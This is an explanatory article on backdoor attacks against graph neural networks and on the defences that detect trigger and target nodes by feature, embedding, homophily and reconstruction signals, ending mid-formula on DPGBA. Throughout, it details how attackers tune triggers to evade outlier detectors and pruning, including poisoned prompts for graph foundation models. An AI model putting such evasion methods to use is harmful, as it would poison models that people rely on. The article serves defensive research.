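# How backdoored nodes differ from clean nodes in graph neural networks: feature, embedding and confidence signals

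## How a graph backdoor works, and which nodes it touches

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. In a social network, they are accounts and friendships. One of the main uses of GNNs is node classification, which means assigning each node to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a GNN might classify papers by research field or predict whether an account is malicious.

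A backdoor attack tampers with the data used to train a graph neural network (GNN). The trained model classifies ordinary nodes about as well as it should, but it assigns a node to a class the attacker chose, the target class, whenever the attacker has attached a certain pattern, the trigger, to that node. The trigger is usually a few extra nodes. Defenders try to find these extra nodes, and the nodes they are attached to, by measuring how they differ from the rest of the graph. The differences they can measure depend on how a GNN makes a prediction.

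### Message passing

Every node has features, a list of numbers that describe it. If the node is a paper, these might record which words occur in its text. Some nodes also have a label for their class. Training adjusts the model until its predictions for the labelled nodes match their labels. Most nodes in the graphs that backdoor researchers use have no label, but their features and edges still affect the predictions for other nodes.

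They do so through message passing. In each layer of the network, every node gathers the current vectors of its neighbours together with its own, merges them into a single vector, and puts the result through a transformation whose parameters come from training. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, write one such step roughly like this:

h(v, k) = ENC( AGGR{ h(u, k−1) : u is v or a neighbour of v } )

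Here h(v, k) is the vector of node v after layer k, and h(v, 0) is its raw features. AGGR is the merging operation, and ENC is the trained transformation. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most common designs, AGGR is a kind of average. The last layer's output vector for a node is the node's embedding. A final step turns the embedding into one score per class, and the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

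Averaging over neighbors works because linked nodes tend to be alike. For example, papers mostly cite papers in their own field. Averaging also makes a node's prediction depend on nodes its owner doesn't control. With two layers, any node within two edges can affect the prediction.

### One attack from start to finish

*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of detecting malicious users on a social network. An attacker cannot easily rewrite other people's profiles or friendships, but creating fake accounts and linking them to existing users is much easier. Many of the platform's training labels come from user reports, so the attacker can also plant some labels.

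Suppose the classes are "genuine" and "malicious", and the attacker wants malicious accounts to pass as genuine. The attacker can see the training graph but not the model the platform will train on it, so they first train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, to test triggers on. Then they pick a small number of existing, unlabelled accounts. They attach a trigger of, say, three fake accounts to each chosen account and get the chosen account labelled "genuine", whatever it really is.

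The platform now trains its model as usual. Many of the planted labels don't match the features and friends of their accounts, so the easiest way for the model to fit those labels is to associate the trigger with the class "genuine". Nothing else in the graph has to change, and a check on ordinary accounts would find nothing wrong.

When a new malicious account joins the platform after training, the model classifies it correctly without a trigger. If the attacker attaches one, the trigger's vectors feed into the account's embedding and the prediction changes to "genuine". Each new account takes the attacker little effort, because most of the work (building the trigger generator and planting the labels) is already done.

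The number of poisoned nodes can be tiny. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, Dai and colleagues poisoned 160, less than 0.1% of the nodes. This percentage somewhat understates the attack, because only about a tenth of the nodes had labels. The planted labels made up around 1% of all labels on that graph, and around 4% on the smallest graph, which had 10 planted labels.

### What the defender sees of each node

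Target nodes, which many papers call victim nodes or poisoned nodes, are the existing accounts to which the attacker attached triggers. A target node has real features and real neighbours, and the attacker has added only some edges and a label. That label is the target class, so in the training graph the node looks like any other labelled member of that class. The label is often wrong, but the defender has no ground truth to check it against.

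The attacker creates the trigger nodes and chooses all their features. These nodes connect only to each other and to the target node, and they usually have no label. A defender who looks for nodes whose label disagrees with the model's prediction can't find an unlabeled trigger node directly, and has to reach it through the target node it is attached to.

All other nodes are clean, but the attack can still affect them. A clean neighbour of a target node is two edges away from the attached trigger node, so a two-layer network can carry the trigger's influence to it. According to the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), one early attack aims to make the model assign every node within reach of the trigger to the target class. Dai and colleagues try to prevent such side effects. Their method avoids target nodes with many neighbours, because the effect of a false label on such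 a node spreads and can lower the model's accuracy enough to raise suspicion.

In most of this research, the defender has the poisoned training graph and can train, inspect and rerun models on it. They do not know which nodes the attacker touched or which class is the target, and in Pan and Chen's version they do not know the type of attack either. They also have no earlier, clean copy of the graph. New nodes that arrive after training have no labels, so the defender has only their features, their edges and whatever the model computes from them.

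### How much it takes to flip a prediction

A toy calculation illustrates the attacker's difficulty. Suppose each node has a single score, which is positive if it points to the target class and negative if it points to the node's true class. A one-layer network takes the plain average of a node's score and its neighbours' scores. If a node and its four neighbours all score −1, the average is −1, and the network assigns the node its true class.

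Attaching one trigger node with score s changes the average to (−5 + s)/6, which is positive only if s is above 5. The trigger node must therefore lean towards the target class more than five times as strongly as the average existing node leans away from it. With three trigger nodes, all linked directly to the target node, the average is (−5 + 3s)/8, so each needs a score above only about 1.67.

If an ordinary member of the target class scores around +1, a single trigger node at 5 is an extreme outlier, while three at 1.67 are only somewhat high. Six trigger nodes would need about 0.83 each, which is below the ordinary score, so none of them would stand out individually. The target node's neighbourhood would still be unusual, because more than half the neighbours would have scores that indicate a class the node itself does not resemble. The attacker can put the whole score in one trigger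 node or spread it over many, but the total has to exceed 5.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) build a defence on this observation in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*. They prove that if a trigger has non-trivial influence on its target node, that influence must appear in the effects of individual trigger nodes, in their joint effect, or in both. The proof concerns influence inside the model, so only experiments can show whether a given detector can distinguish it from normal variation in a large graph.

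Unlike the toy example, which takes a plain average, a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few edges. This can help the attacker. If the four clean neighbours have four edges each and every trigger node has one, the threshold falls from 5 to about 3.1 for a single trigger node, and from 1.67 to about 1 for three. However, extra trigger nodes count in full only if they link directly to the target node, which they don't always do. Yang and colleagues found that the same attack, using three-node triggers, learned to attach them by a single edge on one dataset and by three edges on another.

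An attacker can also leave the edges alone and change the target node's own features. In the toy example, the node's own score would have to rise from −1 to above 4 to outweigh its four neighbours. For a simplified network without nonlinear steps, Pan and Chen split the change in a node's embedding into a part from altered edges and a part from altered features. They also show that a small change in the embedding raises the probability of the target class only if it points in that class's direction.

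### What the designers of each attack tried to hide

Nearly every paper on graph backdoors discusses the same few attacks, mostly by acronym. Each newer attack addresses a weakness in an older one.

**SBA**, the subgraph-based backdoor attack, comes from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*. Its trigger is a small random graph, chosen because a defender can search for a more conspicuous pattern such as a fully connected cluster. Zhang and colleagues designed the attack for classifying whole graphs, such as the network of accounts around one Twitter user. In that setting, a trigger 30% of the size of an average graph made the model assign the target class to 90% of the test graphs. Later researchers adapted SBA to single nodes, where it does much worse. In tests by Dai and colleagues, its better variant succeeded on 43% of triggered nodes on the smallest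 dataset and 11% on the largest.

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Graph Trojaning Attack, or **GTA**, which replaces the fixed pattern with a small neural network that generates a separate trigger for each input. Xi and colleagues argued that this makes the attack stronger and harder to spot, since the poisoned inputs no longer share one pattern. In the version that later papers test on nodes, however, the generator is trained only for attack success, so it can and does produce trigger nodes with extreme features. GTA also needs a fair number of target nodes on a large graph. On the 169,343-paper network, its success rate rose from 37% with 80 target nodes to 95% with 2,400.

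Dai and colleagues designed **UGBA**, the Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack, after noticing that the edges leading to GTA's trigger nodes join very dissimilar nodes, so a defender could ruin the attack by cutting the most dissimilar edges. UGBA penalizes any trigger edge whose two nodes fall below a set cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. It also clusters the nodes of each class and picks representative ones as targets, rather than choosing targets at random, to avoid wasting the budget on near-duplicates.

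Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's generator produces trigger nodes whose feature vectors point in the right direction but have overly large values, which cosine similarity misses because it ignores a vector's length. These nodes lie far outside the normal data, so ordinary outlier detection can find them. Their attack, **DPGBA** (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack), trains the trigger generator against an outlier detector until the detector can no longer separate trigger nodes from clean ones. Researchers call the result an in-distribution trigger. Models memorise such triggers less easily than outliers, so DPGBA adds training terms that make the trigger easier to memorise and push the target nodes' embeddings towards those of the target class.

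**SPEAR** is a feature-based attack. It changes some of the target nodes' own features and adds no nodes or edges, so there are no trigger nodes to find. Pan and Chen chose it as their main test case because it defeats defences that remove edges. Before SPEAR, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) had already placed triggers in a handful of a node's features in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*. They used an explanation tool to rank the features by how much they mattered to the prediction, and concluded that the least important ones were a good place to hide a trigger, because the attack still worked well and a defender was less likely to look there.

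**Clean-label** attacks leave the training labels unchanged. The attacks above are usually dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the training labels of target nodes to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the target nodes already belong to that class. The model can fit their labels from the nodes' own features, so it is less likely to rely on the trigger, and the simplest version of the attack had failed in image classification. Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, nevertheless got success rates between 85% and 98% on graphs of molecules without any refinements. They suspect that a GNN learns every structure that recurs within a class, even if it doesn't need that structure to classify the graphs. Their experiment used whole graphs, but other researchers have since built clean-label attacks on single nodes, including a variant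 of UGBA.

### Success rates and the four standard datasets

Researchers use two numbers to measure how well an attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test nodes without a trigger. A good attack has a high ASR without lowering clean accuracy. A good defence brings the ASR close to zero, also without lowering clean accuracy.

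The usual procedure sets aside 20% of the nodes before the attack. Half of them later receive triggers and are used to measure the ASR, and the other half are left unchanged and used to measure clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues exclude triggered nodes that already belonged to the target class, because counting them would inflate the ASR. On the Pubmed dataset, the class that attackers commonly target holds about a fifth of all nodes, so a trigger with no effect would still have an ASR of nearly 20%.

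Nearly all the experiments use the same four graphs. The last two columns of the table show the number of target nodes in the tests by Dai and colleagues and the accuracy they measured on a graph without an attack.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes | Target nodes | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 10 | 83.1% |
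| Pubmed (citations) | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 40 | 84.9% |
| Flickr (images with shared properties) | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 | 80 | 46.4% |
| OGB-arxiv (citations) | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 160 | 65.5% |

Some papers report slightly different figures. Dai and colleagues give Cora 1,443 features, while Yang and colleagues give 1,433. Yang and colleagues also list about twice as many edges for the three citation graphs, presumably because they count each link in both directions. The accuracy column matters more than these differences, because even a clean model is wrong more often than right on Flickr, so a misclassified node there is not evidence of an attack.

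With no defence in place, UGBA reached an ASR of 92% to 97% on all four graphs tested by Dai and colleagues, and clean accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. GTA's ASR ranged from 75% to 90%. These figures are safer to compare within one paper than between papers. For GTA on OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues report an ASR of 75%, while Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, report 94% with the same number of target nodes. Yang and colleagues use 565 target nodes on that graph instead of 160.

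### Three places to look for trigger nodes

Zhao and colleagues make the broadest claim about how backdoored nodes differ from clean ones. They compared trigger nodes with clean nodes under three attacks, GTA, DPGBA and UGBA (in both its dirty-label and clean-label forms), and concluded that trigger nodes differ in feature values, embeddings and predicted class probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues explain the three differences by how the attack works. A small neural network generates the features of trigger nodes, and their statistics differ slightly from those of real data. Message passing then carries those features into the target node, whose embedding drifts from its original class towards the target class. Because the attacker wants the prediction to flip reliably, the model ends up giving both trigger nodes and target nodes an unusually high probability of belonging to the target class.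 The group's detector, MAD, uses all three differences to delete the nodes and edges that look most anomalous.

The claim covers DPGBA, which was designed to remove the difference in features, but not SPEAR, which has no trigger nodes and which Zhao and colleagues did not test. Any evidence of a feature-based attack like SPEAR must come from the target nodes.

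## Unusual feature values in trigger nodes

Inspecting feature values takes the least computation of any way to look for trigger nodes, because a defender can do it before training a model. In *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao and colleagues attacked Pubmed, where every paper has 500 features, with GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and the clean-label variant of UGBA. For each feature, they plotted the average over the clean nodes alongside the average over the trigger nodes. Under all four attacks, the trigger nodes' averages were far from the clean ones.

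Leaving the labels alone doesn't change how the attacker builds the trigger nodes, so the clean-label result is not surprising. The DPGBA result is surprising because Zhang and Dai designed that attack to remove this kind of difference.

The plot lacks a control. Attackers usually pick 40 target nodes on Pubmed and give each three trigger nodes, so the trigger averages come from about 120 nodes and the clean averages from thousands. Most words are absent from most papers, so the averages for any 120 papers would be somewhat uneven. A random group of 120 clean papers would have shown how much of the gap, which Zhao and colleagues call drastic, is due to chance.

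### Where the odd values come from

UGBA and DPGBA build their triggers with the same kind of small neural network. Dai and colleagues write it like this:

h = MLP(x),  F = W₁h,  A = W₂h

Here x is the target node's features, MLP is a two-layer network, and h is its output, a list of 32 numbers in UGBA. The trained matrices W₁ and W₂ turn h into the trigger nodes' features F and the links between them, A. The generator then rounds the links to 0 or 1, but not the features. On Pubmed, it expands the 32 numbers in h into 1,500 feature values, 500 for each of three trigger nodes. Each value is a weighted sum of those 32 numbers, so it can be positive or negative and is almost never exactly zero.

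Zhao and colleagues blame this design, arguing that the network's linear layers and activation functions (the fixed nonlinear steps between layers) inevitably produce values that are less smooth than real ones. They did not test this with another generator, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the training objective also matters. Zhang and Dai trained DPGBA's generator with and without the term that rewards it for resembling clean nodes. An outlier detector removed almost all the trigger nodes when the term was left out, whereas the attack with the term still succeeded more than 90% of the time against the same detector.

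The generator's training objective also affects the trigger nodes' feature values. If the attacker trains the generator only to flip predictions, it will drift towards extreme values, because models memorise outliers more easily.

### Word counts, word weights and text embeddings

How odd a generated value looks depends on the real data. Zhang and Dai describe the features of all four standard datasets:

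| Dataset | What a feature records | What would be impossible in a real node |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | Whether a certain word occurs (0 or 1) | Any value between 0 and 1 |
| Pubmed | A word's frequency, with more weight for rare words | Negative values |
| Flickr | Words that describe an image | Negative values |
| OGB-arxiv | The average of the paper's word embeddings (128 numbers) | Nothing obvious |

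Feature values in the original Cora data are all 0 or 1, so a defender could detect most generated nodes by checking for any other value. OGB-arxiv has no such rule, so a generated vector there can be unusual but not plainly impossible.

These rules also show how much the standard experiments favor the attacker, who can write values directly into the feature table. On a real platform, users submit text or a profile and the platform computes the features, so a word count of −0.4 could never occur.

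In *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce ChemGuard, a validity check that accepts a molecule only if chemistry software can read its text form and rebuild the same graph from it. Many triggers from existing graph attacks fail this check. But they also built an attack that attaches chemically feasible fragments to atoms with room for another bond. All its poisoned molecules pass ChemGuard, and its success rate remains high.

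### The plot and the detector measure different things

To draw the Pubmed plot, Zhao and colleagues had to know which nodes were trigger nodes. For feature j and a group of nodes S, the plotted value is

m(j, S) = (1/|S|) · Σ x(i, j), summed over the nodes i in S

where x(i, j) is the value of feature j in node i. A defender doesn't know which nodes belong in the trigger group, so MAD, the group's detector, needs a score it can compute for one node at a time. It uses the standard deviation of the node's own features, which Zhao and colleagues define as

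μ(i) = (1/d) · Σ x(i, j)

σ(i) = √( (1/d) · Σ (x(i, j) − μ(i))² )

where both sums run over the node's d features. MAD flags nodes whose σ is unusually large.

The plot is not direct evidence that this score works. In the example below, each node has four features and the detector flags any σ above 0.3.

| Node | Features | Mean | Standard deviation | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean node | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 | No |
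| Trigger node with the same values in reverse order | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 | No |
| Trigger node with evenly spread values | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | No |
| Clean node with one dominant word | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | Yes |

If all the trigger nodes were like the reversed one, the plot would show a large difference, because the words common among clean nodes would be missing from the trigger nodes and vice versa. Their standard deviations would not differ from those of clean nodes, since standard deviation doesn't depend on which feature has which value. The evenly spread trigger node would also stand out in the plot. The detector misses it, because its standard deviation is unusually low and the MAD test only flags high ones, and wrongly flags a clean node instead.

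The score does detect unusually large feature values. If an attacker multiplies all of a node's features by 10, σ also grows tenfold. The squared length of a feature vector equals d · (σ² + μ²), so when a node's values average close to zero, σ is about the vector's length divided by √d. The score is therefore well suited to detecting UGBA's overlong trigger vectors.

### The feature check on its own

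Zhao and colleagues tested the feature check against DPGBA without MAD's other two checks. With no defence, DPGBA's ASR was at least 90% on all four datasets. The feature check alone reduced it sharply on all four and barely changed clean accuracy. One of the four, OGB-arxiv, uses dense embeddings as features, with no telltale zeros, so the check must be detecting the spread of the values there rather than impossible values. There are no comparable results for GTA or either version of UGBA.

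This works even though the attack was trained to look normal. Zhang and Dai even chose only typical nodes as clean examples for the detector that DPGBA's generator learns to fool, so that the generator can't succeed by imitating the graph's natural outliers. But the generator can fool that detector without matching clean nodes on every statistic. For example, all four nodes in the table above have a mean of 0.2, so a detector that relied on the mean would accept them all, whatever their standard deviations. DPGBA's training doesn't explicitly constrain standard deviation, and other parts of the training push the features towards whatever makes the attack succeed.

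The result depends on the threshold. When Zhao and colleagues raised it, so that MAD removed fewer nodes, DPGBA's ASR stayed very low up to a standard deviation of 0.018 on Cora and 0.05 on Flickr, then rose significantly. They advise tuning the threshold for each dataset, but a defender can't tune it as they did, because measuring the ASR requires the attacker's triggers. In their main experiments, they instead removed a fixed share of nodes, those with the highest scores.

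The Cora threshold also reveals something about the data. If every feature were 0 or 1, a paper with just one of the 1,433 dictionary words would already have a standard deviation of 0.026, and the detector would flag practically everything. Zhao and colleagues must therefore have rescaled the features, and a common way to do this is to divide each node's values by their total. The choice reverses which clean nodes look suspicious:

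| Words in the paper | σ with 0/1 features | σ after dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.117 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.003 |

With 0/1 features, papers with many dictionary words score highest. After rescaling, papers with very few score highest, and a clean paper with only two dictionary words scores just above the 0.018 threshold. On data like this, a clean node's score measures little more than how much text it has.

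### Trigger nodes copied from real ones

If an attacker copies a trigger node's features from a clean node, no test of that node's features alone can tell the two apart. According to Dai and colleagues, one version of SBA, SBA-Samp, does this by taking its trigger features from randomly chosen nodes in the training graph. The other version, SBA-Gen, draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes. If the attacker matches the mean and variance separately for each feature, SBA-Gen's trigger nodes should pass both the comparison of averages and the standard-deviation check. On word data they would still be easy to spot, because a normal distribution produces negative values and hardly any zeros.

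Neither version is a strong attack on single nodes, however, and recent attackers have tried to get natural features without this loss of power.

Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, attack graph foundation models, which are large pretrained models for many kinds of graph. They target models that use a language model to read each node's text. The attacker publishes a poisoned prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the model to a task. The researchers thought anomaly detectors might notice generated text, so they give trigger nodes existing texts from the graph that are similar to the target node's text. On Cora, with the smallest training set they tried, a three-node trigger succeeded 94% of the time and a single trigger node 84%. Clean accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

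Real text alone did not achieve this. When Xue and colleagues gave UGBA's trigger nodes random texts from around the target node, the attack success rate (ASR) was 66%, and clean accuracy fell from 71% to 38%. Their own attack also has a language model rewrite the target node's text so that it leans towards the target class. The trigger nodes look natural partly because the target node carries some of the trigger. A defender could also search the graph for nodes with identical text, since the trigger nodes' text is copied.

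Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, take small subgraphs of real data around members of the target class, keep the most representative ones, and then optimise them as triggers, so the final features are no longer copies of real ones. Averaged over models trained in several ways, the attack succeeded on 92% to 96% of triggered nodes across four datasets, and an outlier detector made almost no difference. Liu and Li use a term based on cosine similarity to keep triggers inconspicuous, as in UGBA, so these triggers could have the same oversized values. A standard-deviation check might therefore still work on them, but Liu and Li did not try one.

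In attacks on whole graphs, the trigger can be a type of node that already occurs in the data. *A semantic backdoor attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) uses such a trigger, for example a bromine atom in a molecule. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) does this without changing any labels. A bromine atom has the same type in a poisoned molecule as in any other, so the only unusual thing is how often it appears with the target class. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) instead generates the trigger's features, but restricts them according to what they mean in practice.

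### Attacks without trigger nodes

With a feature-based attack like SPEAR, only the target nodes can have unusual values. According to Pan and Chen, SPEAR finds the features that matter most across the whole graph and puts the trigger in them. This need not change the standard deviation of a node's features much. Adding five words to a 20-word paper in Cora, where features are 0 or 1, would raise it from 0.117 to 0.131, the same as for any genuine 25-word paper.

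Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, edit only the text of the target nodes. Their generator produces an embedding that favours the target class, and a decoder turns it into words. The attacker either replaces the node's text with these words or appends them to it. A standard text encoder then computes the node's features from the new text, so the features are always ones that real text can produce. With no defence, replacement succeeded on more than 99% of triggered nodes on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, and appending succeeded on 96% to nearly 100%. An outlier filter had no effect on the success rate of replacement. It lowered the success rate of appending to 82% on OGB-arxiv, but the rate stayed at 95% or more on the other two datasets.

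The type of features affected attack success far more than the filter did. On Cora, Luo and colleagues compared a bag-of-words encoding with two modern encoders that produce dense embeddings. With bag-of-words features, replacing the text succeeded 51% of the time and appending to it only 19%. With the modern encoders, every success rate was above 95%. Sparse word features make invented feature values easy to spot and a trigger harder to hide in actual text. Dense embeddings, which newer systems tend to use, offer neither advantage.

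A defender who has the original text can still check how naturally it reads. Luo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. With the encoder that worked best for the attack, perplexity on Cora was 175 for replaced texts and 95 for texts with an appended trigger. The appended versions were closer to clean text, so an attacker can accept slightly less success in exchange for a trigger that reads more naturally.

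## Whether a node fits its neighbourhood: similarity and reconstruction error

A node can have ordinary features and still not fit its neighbourhood. In a citation network, for example, a paper on protein folding would be out of place if it cited only papers on medieval law. To find such nodes, a defender has to compare each node with its neighbours. Some defences directly measure how similar linked nodes are, while others train a model to reconstruct each node and measure the error.

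### Cutting the least similar edges

The simplest of these defences is Prune, which Dai and colleagues introduced in the same paper as UGBA. Prune computes the cosine similarity of the two nodes on every edge,

cos(u, v) = (x(u) · x(v)) / (‖x(u)‖ ‖x(v)‖)

where x(u) is the feature vector of node u and ‖x(u)‖ is its length. It then deletes the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity. If the edge between a trigger and its target node is among them, message passing can no longer carry the trigger's influence. A stricter version also discards the labels of the nodes at both ends of a deleted edge, because the attacker may have planted them.

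Dai and colleagues tested this on OGB-arxiv with an unusually large attack of 2,400 target nodes. Prune lowered GTA's ASR from 94.8% to 1.4%, and discarding labels lowered it to 0.04%. SBA-Gen's ASR fell less, from 71% to 31% and then to 15%. Its trigger features have a realistic mean and variance, but that doesn't make a trigger node similar to the particular node it is attached to.

Even in that attack, most of the edges Prune deleted were genuine citations. The triggers had at most 14,400 edges in total (six per three-node trigger), and Prune deleted a tenth of the graph's edges, which is several times as many. Without any attack, pruning lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, and not at all on Pubmed.

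UGBA's similarity penalty is the reply to Prune. The trigger generator pays

max(0, T − cos(u, v))

for every edge inside the trigger and for the edge to the target node, so it has no incentive to make the nodes more similar than the threshold T. The right threshold depends on how similar genuine neighbours are. On Pubmed, T had to be above 0.2, while on OGB-arxiv Dai and colleagues only tried values from 0.6 upwards. With the penalty in place, UGBA still succeeded on at least 90% of triggered nodes on all four datasets after pruning. On OGB-arxiv, the similarities of its trigger edges blended in with those of clean edges, whereas GTA's were clearly lower.

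Prune can help SPEAR, an attack that adds no edges, by removing genuine neighbours that would have counteracted the trigger. In tests by Pan and Chen, pruning raised SPEAR's attack success rate by two to three points on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, but lowered it by four on Flickr.

### Feature homophily

Prune looks at one edge at a time. Pan and Chen instead compare a node with all its neighbours at once. They define the feature homophily of node v as

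H(v) = sim( x(v), AGGR{ x(u) : u is a neighbour of v } )

where AGGR is usually the average and sim is usually cosine similarity. A paper whose vocabulary matches the average vocabulary of the papers around it has high feature homophily. They measured it under four attacks:

| Attack | Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these nodes attacked | Clean | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
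| GTA | Target | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| GTA | Trigger | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| UGBA | Target | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| UGBA | Trigger | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA | Target | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| DPGBA | Trigger | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| SPEAR | Target | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

(Clean nodes in the SPEAR experiment averaged 0.81 on OGB-arxiv rather than 0.83.)

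Every attacked group has a lower average similarity to its neighbours than the clean nodes, but the gap varies widely. GTA's trigger nodes have nothing in common with their neighbours. UGBA's trigger nodes come close to the clean average, as expected from its similarity penalty. DPGBA has no such penalty, and its trigger nodes fit their neighbourhoods badly even though their features look normal in isolation.

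Word features are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two real nodes on Cora, Pubmed or Flickr can't be negative either. Pan and Chen report negative similarities for GTA on all three datasets and for DPGBA on Flickr. Unless they centred the features first, the trigger nodes in those cases must contain impossible negative feature values.

In the OGB-arxiv experiments, SPEAR changed only 5 of each target node's 128 features, yet the node's average similarity to its neighbours fell from about 0.81 to 0.09. Five values can lower the similarity that much only if they are very large, probably outweighing the other 123 combined. An attack that is invisible in the graph's edges may therefore be easy to detect from the features alone, at least on this dataset.

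The table shows only averages, so a defender can't tell from it how many individual nodes they could pick out. On Cora, for example, UGBA's target nodes average 0.125 and clean nodes average 0.177. Pan and Chen don't report the spread, but if both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold that flags the lowest 3% of clean nodes would be at about 0.083. Only a fifth of the target nodes would be below it. With 40 target nodes, the defender would find 8 of them, along with more than 60 clean nodes. Clean nodes can score this low because some genuine papers cite outside their own field.

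Averaging over neighbours also hides small triggers on well-connected nodes. If a target node has 50 real neighbours, adding one trigger node with feature values of ordinary size hardly changes the average, although Prune could still catch the edge between them.

### What the homophily theorem assumes

Pan and Chen also present a theorem that any effective graph backdoor attack makes the average feature homophily of backdoored nodes lower than that of clean nodes. Most of this conclusion is already in the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem does not show that every effective attack must produce this difference.

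For the proof, they define homophily as the inner product x(v) · m(v), where m(v) is the average of the neighbours' features. They then assume that the clean nodes' average homophily is at least as high as the average over the whole graph. Suppose a share q of the nodes is backdoored, and write H_C and H_B for the averages of the clean and backdoored nodes. The average over the whole graph is

μ = (1 − q) · H_C + q · H_B

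so H_C ≥ μ is true exactly when H_C ≥ H_B. That is the theorem itself, except that it allows a tie.

The rest of the proof is an argument for why homophily should fall. It treats feature-based attacks and attacks with trigger nodes separately.

In a feature-based attack, the neighbours stay the same and the target node's features change by some amount Δx. Let g be the direction that raises the probability of the target class. Pan and Chen split the change into a part along g and a remainder r at right angles to it, Δx = λg + r with λ above zero, which gives

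new homophily = x · m + λ(g · m) + r · m

They assume that g · m is negative on average, meaning the neighbours' features point away from the target class. They also assume that r · m is not positive on average, because r does not help the attack and a rational attacker would have no reason to use it to raise homophily. These two assumptions directly imply that homophily falls.

The first of these assumptions is reasonable for dirty-label attacks, since the neighbours mostly share the target node's true class. In a clean-label attack, most of the neighbours belong to the target class, so g · m is probably positive and the argument no longer holds. None of the four attacks in the table is a clean-label attack. The assumption about r fails once the attacker knows the defender is measuring homophily, because the attacker then has a good reason to use r to raise homophily.

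Attaching a trigger node can raise a target node's homophily, although Pan and Chen assume that such attacks lower it by some fixed margin. For example, a target node has a feature vector of length 1 and four neighbours, and its inner product with each neighbour is 0.3. Its homophily is the average of these inner products, 0.3. The attacker then attaches a trigger node whose feature vector has length 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the target node's. Their inner product is 1.5, so the homophily rises to (4 × 0.3 + 1.5) / 5 = 0.54. UGBA's trigger nodes are also similar to the target node and have overly long feature vectors.

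The table uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, and UGBA's target nodes do have lower homophily by this metric. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem, but they cover only four attacks.

A target node's homophily can also fall and still be above the clean average if it started far above it. This could happen with UGBA, which deliberately picks representative nodes, because these may fit their neighbourhoods unusually well before the attack.

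Pan and Chen argue that a similarity penalty can narrow the gap for trigger nodes but not close it, because it only makes a trigger node resemble the target node, not the other trigger nodes. But UGBA's penalty also covers the edges inside the trigger, which may be why its trigger nodes reach 0.80 on OGB-arxiv. A higher threshold might close the rest of the gap.

### Nodes that are hard to reconstruct

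Unlike cosine similarity, which is a fixed formula, an autoencoder can learn from the graph what normal nodes look like. It is a neural network that compresses each node's information into a short vector and then tries to reconstruct the original from it. Since nearly all the nodes it trains on are clean, it learns to reconstruct ordinary patterns well and unusual ones poorly. A node's reconstruction error is the size of the difference between the original and the reconstruction.

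Zhang and Dai's defence, OD (outlier detection), uses this idea. It trains an existing autoencoder, DOMINANT, on the poisoned graph to reconstruct every node's features and links, then removes the 3% of nodes with the highest errors. OD applies the same threshold to nodes that arrive after training.

OD reduced the attack success rate of GTA and UGBA to 0% on all four datasets. Ordinary classification errors would normally put a few nodes in the target class, so Zhang and Dai presumably counted an attack as a failure whenever OD removed its trigger. UGBA's similarity penalty didn't help, because its feature vectors have large magnitudes, which makes them hard to reconstruct whatever their direction. OD barely affected SBA, whose triggers imitate real features.

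Removing 3% of nodes again removes many clean ones. On Pubmed, that is several hundred nodes, far more than the roughly 120 trigger nodes. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the graph evidently has enough redundancy to tolerate the loss.

DPGBA is the reply to OD. Its generator and the outlier detector it trains against, f, pull the following sum in opposite directions:

Σ log f(v) + Σ log(1 − f(g))

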